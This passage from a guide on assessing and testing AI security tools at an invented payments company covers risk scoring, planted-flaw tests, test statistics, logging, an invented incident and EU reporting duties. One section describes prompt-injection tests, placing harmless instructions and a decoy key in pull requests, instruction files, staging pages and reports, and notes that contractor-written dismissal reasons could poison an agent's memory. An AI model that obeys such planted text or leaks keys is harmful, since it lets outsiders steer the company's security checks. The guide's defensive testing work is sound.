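AIVSS gives its own ten examples very similar scores. Their CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, with three rated Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. With the agent factors included, seven are Critical and three are High, so the scores don't help much in choosing where to start. They end up so close because the formula raises the score most of the way from the CVSS score to 10 for any highly capable agent. All ten examples also assume weak or no mitigation.

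The score barely changes when a tool goes from giving advice to acting as a gate, because no single factor can add more than one point. If a person had to approve everything the public relations agent did, its autonomy rating would fall from 1 to 0, but its score would fall only from 8.9 to 8.4. An assessor could also count the same approval as strong mitigation, which would bring the score down to 5.7, so one careful assessor could rate the arrangement High and another Medium.

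Mitigation can lower the AIVSS score below the CVSS score, although OWASP describes the CVSS score as the floor. OWASP's example of an agent that misuses tools scores 9.4 on CVSS and 9.9 on AIVSS. With strong mitigation, the AIVSS score would fall to 6.6 (9.9 × 0.67). OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional.

Difficulty of detection also has little influence. It counts mainly through a factor called opacity, which measures how hard it is to trace an agent's decisions. This is a serious weakness when a tool's worst failure is failing to give a warning.

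OWASP warns against averaging scores or using decimals to rank findings within the same severity band. It is also developing a companion method that uses decision trees, in which a series of questions leads to an action. The payments company has few enough records to use a simple version now. It can keep its severity, likelihood and detection ratings separate, then ask of each record whether the failure could seriously harm customers and whether the company would notice it before that harm occurred.

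If a scenario could cause serious harm without anyone noticing, the owner should act before the next release, however unlikely it seems. This applies to the persuasive description and the false memory. It also applies to the wrongly closed report until the company has a better way to catch the mistake than the reporter's reply. The hostile server can wait a little longer if the decoy key and the log of visited pages are already in place, because the company would then have a good chance of noticing the failure.

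## How to test the scenarios and keep them current

The test field in a scenario record holds only a sentence, such as "submit a planted flaw with a plain description, then with a persuasive one". To repeat the test later and get comparable results, the payments company has to write down which flaws to use, what the right answers are, how often to run the tool and what result counts as a failure. It should define failure before the first run, because a team that has already seen a poor result may talk itself into accepting it.

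### Flaws planted in a private copy

A seeded defect is a known flaw that the company plants to check whether a tool still finds it. The company should plant it in a private copy of the repository that has no real credentials and no connection to the release pipeline, so nobody can ship the flaw by accident.

The company's own past vulnerabilities are the best source of test cases, and Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri used them in their Airbnb test. Undoing an old fix restores a realistic flaw, but if the code is public, the model may have seen the fix in training. *PatchBench* (2026) reduces that risk by moving an old flaw into a newer version of the project and altering the code around it.

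A planted flaw also has to work, and a test that fails on the vulnerable code and passes on the repaired code can check this. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) drew on a collection of 106 vulnerabilities with such tests. Automatically generated flaws need this check most. In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025), only about 4% of artificial candidates failed in the same way as the real vulnerabilities.

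The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, used flaws that experts wrote by hand and placed in real open-source projects. Teams did not know the flaws' types or locations, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025). *PatchIsland* (2026) points out that the projects could also contain real flaws nobody knew about, and the competition gave credit for finding them. The payments company should likewise check an unexpected finding before counting it as a false alarm.

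Each planted flaw needs a matched clean sample, which is the same code with the flaw repaired. Otherwise a tool that flags everything would pass. Alexopoulos and colleagues read ten flagged clean files by hand for each combination of flaw type and model, few enough for a small team to do the same.

If a tool has a memory, the test copy should have a separate one, which the company deletes after the test. Otherwise, when a developer closes a planted alert with the reason "only a test", the tool may store that reason and start ignoring similar alerts.

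### Harmless instructions and deliberate outages

To test for prompt injection, the company can put a harmless instruction in each input that outsiders or contractors can write.

| Input | What the planted text asks for | The test fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Pull request description | A made-up word in the review | The word appears as a result of the request |
| Instruction file in an unmerged change | A different made-up word | The word appears, or the log shows that the tool loaded the file |
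| Page on a clean staging server | A worthless decoy key | The agent sends the key |
| Outsider's vulnerability report | A made-up label | The assistant applies the label |
| Reason for dismissing an alert | A made-up word in later explanations | The word appears in a later explanation |

Passing a test is weak evidence that a tool will resist an attack, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until it works. A failed test can also overstate the danger, since a model that follows a harmless test instruction may still refuse a harmful one.

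An engineer can run a more reliable test without the model by using the agent's machine and permissions to try to read the decoy key, contact an outside server and merge a change. If any of these attempts succeeds, a hijacked agent could do the same. The company should run both kinds of test in a private copy of the real pipeline, because simulators missed most of the working attacks in the GitInject study.

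To test outages, the company can block the model's service, set the spending limit close to zero, submit an overlong file and return an answer the pipeline can't read. Each time, the pipeline should record the check as unfinished, alert someone and follow the company's outage rule, including the later review of any changes the rule let through. Ordinary software controls these steps, so running each test once after a pipeline change is usually enough.

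### How many flaws a test needs

If a tool misses a share *p* of flaws, its chance of catching all *n* in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent flaws, none missed | The true miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A quick approximation is 3 ÷ n, which gives 5% for 60 trials. The formula used earlier for failed attacks gives 6% because it uses the upper end of a two-sided interval, which is a slightly stricter standard.

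One miss in 60 raises the limit on the miss rate to 7.7%, and the company would need to test 93 flaws with only one miss to bring it back below 5%. The limit is also higher for individual types of flaw. If the 60 flaws cover six types, with ten of each, a perfect score still leaves a possible miss rate of 26% for any one type. The limit applies only to flaws like those in the test, so testing 60 database injection flaws provides no evidence about whether the tool catches access-control flaws, such as one that lets the wrong person read an invoice.

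#### Why repeated runs don't add flaws

Suppose the company has only 12 planted flaws and runs the filter five times on each. All 60 results are correct, but those 12 flaws may be easy for the filter to detect every time. Counting 12 flaws instead of 60 results raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 5% to 22%.

A standard formula estimates how much information the repeated runs add:

effective number = nm ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

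Here *n* is the number of flaws, *m* is the number of runs on each, and *ρ* measures how similar the results for the same flaw are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 12 flaws, five runs on each and a *ρ* of 0.5, the 60 results give about as much information as 20 independent ones.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, handles this by resampling. It repeatedly draws random samples of test items, keeping all the runs on an item together, and estimates the uncertainty from the spread of the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats reworded versions of one question the same way, and cites research that found published error margins are typically 40 to 60% too small. By the same reasoning, renaming the variables in a planted flaw doesn't create another independent flaw. Resampling fails when the tool misses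 nothing, because every sample then has a miss rate of zero. In that case, the company should use the formula for the upper limit, counting each flaw once.

Repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency. If an attacker can resubmit a change until the reviewer approves it, the company should count a flaw as caught only when the reviewer catches it in every run.

### Comparing two model versions

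Both versions should run on the same samples, so that a difference in sample difficulty isn't mistaken for a difference between the versions. Suppose they give these results on 60 planted flaws.

| | New version catches | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 46 | 8 |
| Old version misses | 1 | 5 |

Of the 60 flaws, the old version caught 54 and the new one 47. They disagreed on nine, with eight caught only by the old version and one only by the new. Only these nine show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would be 2 × (1 + 9) ÷ 2⁹, or 3.9%. Treating the results as two separate groups of 60 would give about 8%, so the company might wrongly attribute the decline to chance.

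The company should make the same comparison on the clean samples. If it runs 20 such independent tests on an unchanged tool, the chance of at least one false "significant" result is up to 64%. *evalci* therefore corrects for every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report.

A test that finds no difference doesn't prove that the new version is safe. If each version caught three flaws that the other missed, they would tie, but the new one could still be up to 6.7 percentage points worse. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for choosing the sample size in advance. If the versions disagree on 10% of flaws, the company would need to test them on about 110 flaws to rule out a loss of more than 5 points, even if they tied exactly.

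*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also compares a model with itself. Doing the same here is a sensible first step because it shows how many verdicts change by chance alone.

### When to test again

| What changed | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier retires the dated version behind the filter | Planted flaws, clean samples and test instructions |
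| Prompt | Someone adds a reminder to avoid false alarms | Planted flaws and clean samples |
| Permission | The AI reviewer can now approve payment code | The engineer's test of the agent's access, after rewriting the scenario |
| Input source | The report assistant starts reading attachments | A harmless instruction in an attachment |
| Supplier | The review service moves to another model provider | All tests, including outages |

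Small changes belong on this list, since even a one-line reminder about false alarms lowered recall in the study by Shahriar and colleagues.

A short weekly test can catch model updates that the supplier doesn't announce. Suppose the company picks 20 flaws, each of which the tool catches 99% of the time, and investigates whenever the tool misses two or more. A false alarm would occur in about 2% of weeks. If an unannounced update cut the catch rate to 80%, the first test afterwards would have a 93% chance of detecting the drop. The test works because the tool finds these flaws easily, but for the same reason it can't measure overall recall.

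### Running the new version alongside the old one

Planted flaws can't reproduce everything in the company's real work. Before the new version can dismiss an alert or block a change, the company should run it on live alerts and code changes while acting only on the old version's verdicts. Developers shouldn't see the new verdicts, because they might act on them. The new version needs no access to post comments or write to anything during this trial.

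If the two versions of the filter disagree on 60 of a month's 1,000 alerts, a person can check those in about ten hours. Checking them won't reveal flaws that both versions dismiss, so the company still needs the planted flaws and a sample of the alerts that both dismissed. At 50 real alerts a month, it would take about five weeks for 60 real alerts to pass through.

The trial roughly doubles spending on model calls. The company should decide beforehand what would end it, such as the new version missing one flaw in payment code that the old version caught. If the new version passes, it can start blocking changes in one low-risk repository while the old version stays ready to take over.

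### Records for reconstructing a failure

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Input | Shows exactly what the tool read, including any text it cut off |
| Versions | Identifies the model, prompt, scanner rules, instruction files and memories in use |
| Tool calls and their results | Shows which files the agent opened and which commands it ran |
| Verdict and explanation | Links a dismissal to the claim it relied on |
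| Overrides | Shows who changed the verdict, when and why |
| Unfinished checks | Distinguishes an empty result from a timeout, refusal or error |

The agent should not be able to edit these records. The surrounding software should write them, because an agent's own account of its work may be wrong.

Keeping all these records creates risks. The inputs may include customers' messages, tool results may include passwords, and the explanations describe flaws that nobody has fixed, so an intruder who reads the records gets a list of weaknesses. Overrides also record how individual employees work, which can discourage people from correcting the tool if managers use the records to judge them.

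The company can store a commit hash instead of a second copy of the code, and remove passwords before saving a tool's output. It could keep the full text for a few months and the versions and verdicts for longer. A hash of a deleted message can prove which message the tool read, but the text can't be recovered from it, so a short retention period may leave an old failure unexplained.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is a law on the security of software and connected devices. From December 2027, the products it covers must, where their risk assessment calls for it, record relevant internal activity and process only the data they need.

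### A dismissed alert that was real

The payments company's open-source library includes a function that lets a shop search its orders. In this invented incident, the alert filter has a correct memory that a shared helper cleans all text before it reaches the database. On 4 January 2027, a developer rewrites the helper and accidentally removes the cleaning step. In February, the scanner raises an alert about the search function, and the filter dismisses it because of the outdated memory.

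On the morning of 2 March, a shop reports that an outsider has copied its order records. By 3 p.m., an engineer has found the flaw, matched it to the shop's logs and found the dismissed alert.

**Suspending the filter.** The application security lead saves the filter's records and memories before anyone edits them, then stops it from dismissing alerts. Developers receive every alert, about 48 each working day, which together take roughly eight hours to check. Having the model explain the alerts could save time, but only with its memories turned off, because a false memory could mislead the developers too.

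**Finding the cause.** An engineer replays the alert ten times with the same model and prompt. The filter dismisses it every time with the memory and never without it, so a timeout or a silent model update is unlikely to be the cause. The version history shows that the memory was accurate until the helper changed. The company finds no sign of an attack on the filter, so it classes the dismissal as an operational failure, even though an attacker later exploited the flaw.

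**Rechecking past dismissals.** The filter dismissed about 1,730 alerts between 4 January and 2 March. The company checks them in this order:

1. People read the 140 dismissals that cite the false memory, which takes about 23 hours.
2. They read 210 more that involve the same helper or other memories about cleaning text, which takes 35 hours.
3. A different model, without memories, judges the remaining 1,380. People read the 90 that it would have passed on, which takes 15 hours.

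A small random sample could not show that the last group contains no real flaws. If people read 60 of the 1,380 and found none, about 65 could still remain at the upper 95% confidence limit. If they read 300 and found none, about 12 could remain. The second model is more thorough, but it may miss some of the same flaws as the filter.

The company also has to look for other decisions that relied on the dismissals. The AI reviewer may have approved changes whose alerts the filter had removed, and the ticket tracker may have marked old flaws as fixed. The company has to check older releases of the library as well as the current code, because shops may still use them.

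**Amending the scenario.** The false memory record listed this failure only as a remaining risk. The company now gives it a separate record.

| Field | Old record | New record |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A contractor gives a false reason for a dismissal | An honest code change makes a true memory false |
| Existing safeguard | An administrator approves each memory | The memory expires when the code it describes changes |
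| Sign of failure | A jump in dismissals that cite one memory | A dismissal cites a memory older than the latest change to that code |
| Evidence | Inferred | Realized |
| Test | Check whether a proposed memory would hide a known flaw | Remove the cleaning step in a private copy and check that the filter passes on the alert |

The company adds the flaw and its repaired version to the planted samples. It lets the filter dismiss alerts again only after the filter passes the new test and a trial run alongside the developers' decisions.

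### Reporting duties for software makers

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in someone's system without permission. Severe incidents include those that put malicious code into the product or its users' systems. A tampered release of a commercial scanner, like the one in the Trivy attack, would clearly qualify. These duties also cover products already on the market.

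A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name, even free of charge. Open-source software counts only if someone supplies it commercially. The payments company doesn't charge for its library, but the Act's introduction lists, as an example of commercial supply, a software platform through which the maker earns money from other services. If shops in the EU use the library to reach the company's paid service, the company should probably treat it as covered and confirm this with a lawyer.

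Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the Act doesn't cover software that people only access remotely, unless it supports the functions of a covered product. The Act therefore probably doesn't cover the customer website, but it may cover the payment service behind the library, because the library can't work without that service.

The clock starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event. Under the European Commission's guidance, a manufacturer is aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities to use it when they interpret the rules (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). In the invented incident, the company became aware at 3 p.m. on 2 March.

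| Report | Legal deadline | Deadline in the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 3 March, 3 p.m. |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | 5 March, 3 p.m. |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | 20 March, if the fix is ready on 6 March |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the fuller notification | Applies if the event also counts as a severe incident |

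These are deadlines, and the Act also requires reports "without undue delay". The company must tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, how to protect themselves.

Reports go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and a national response team through a website that ENISA runs. A report sent to the wrong national team may be invalid (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The company should therefore identify the right team now and rehearse the early warning in its incident tests. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the fields in each report. Vulnerability reports have no field for when the manufacturer became aware of the vulnerability, so the company's own records have to show it.

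Addleshaw Goddard puts the maximum fine for breaking the reporting rules at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Micro and small enterprises can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. The Act's reporting duties start before its article on fines does, so on a literal reading fines would apply only from 11 December 2027. A company should get legal advice before relying on that reading.

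Other EU laws may apply to the same incident. A financial company covered by DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Under the GDPR, the organisation responsible for personal data has 72 hours to report a breach to its data protection authority.

The Act doesn't require a report just because an AI filter dismissed a real alert. Reporting would have been voluntary if the company had found the flaw before anyone exploited it and no severe incident had occurred. Reporting is also voluntary for a flaw in a supplier's component that nobody has exploited in the company's own product, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

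Article 15 allows anyone to report vulnerabilities, threats, incidents and near misses voluntarily, and under the Act, reporting alone doesn't increase liability. Markovic reported that the website did not yet accept voluntary reports at launch. If the company decides it doesn't have to report an event, it should record who decided and on what evidence, in case proof of exploitation turns up later.
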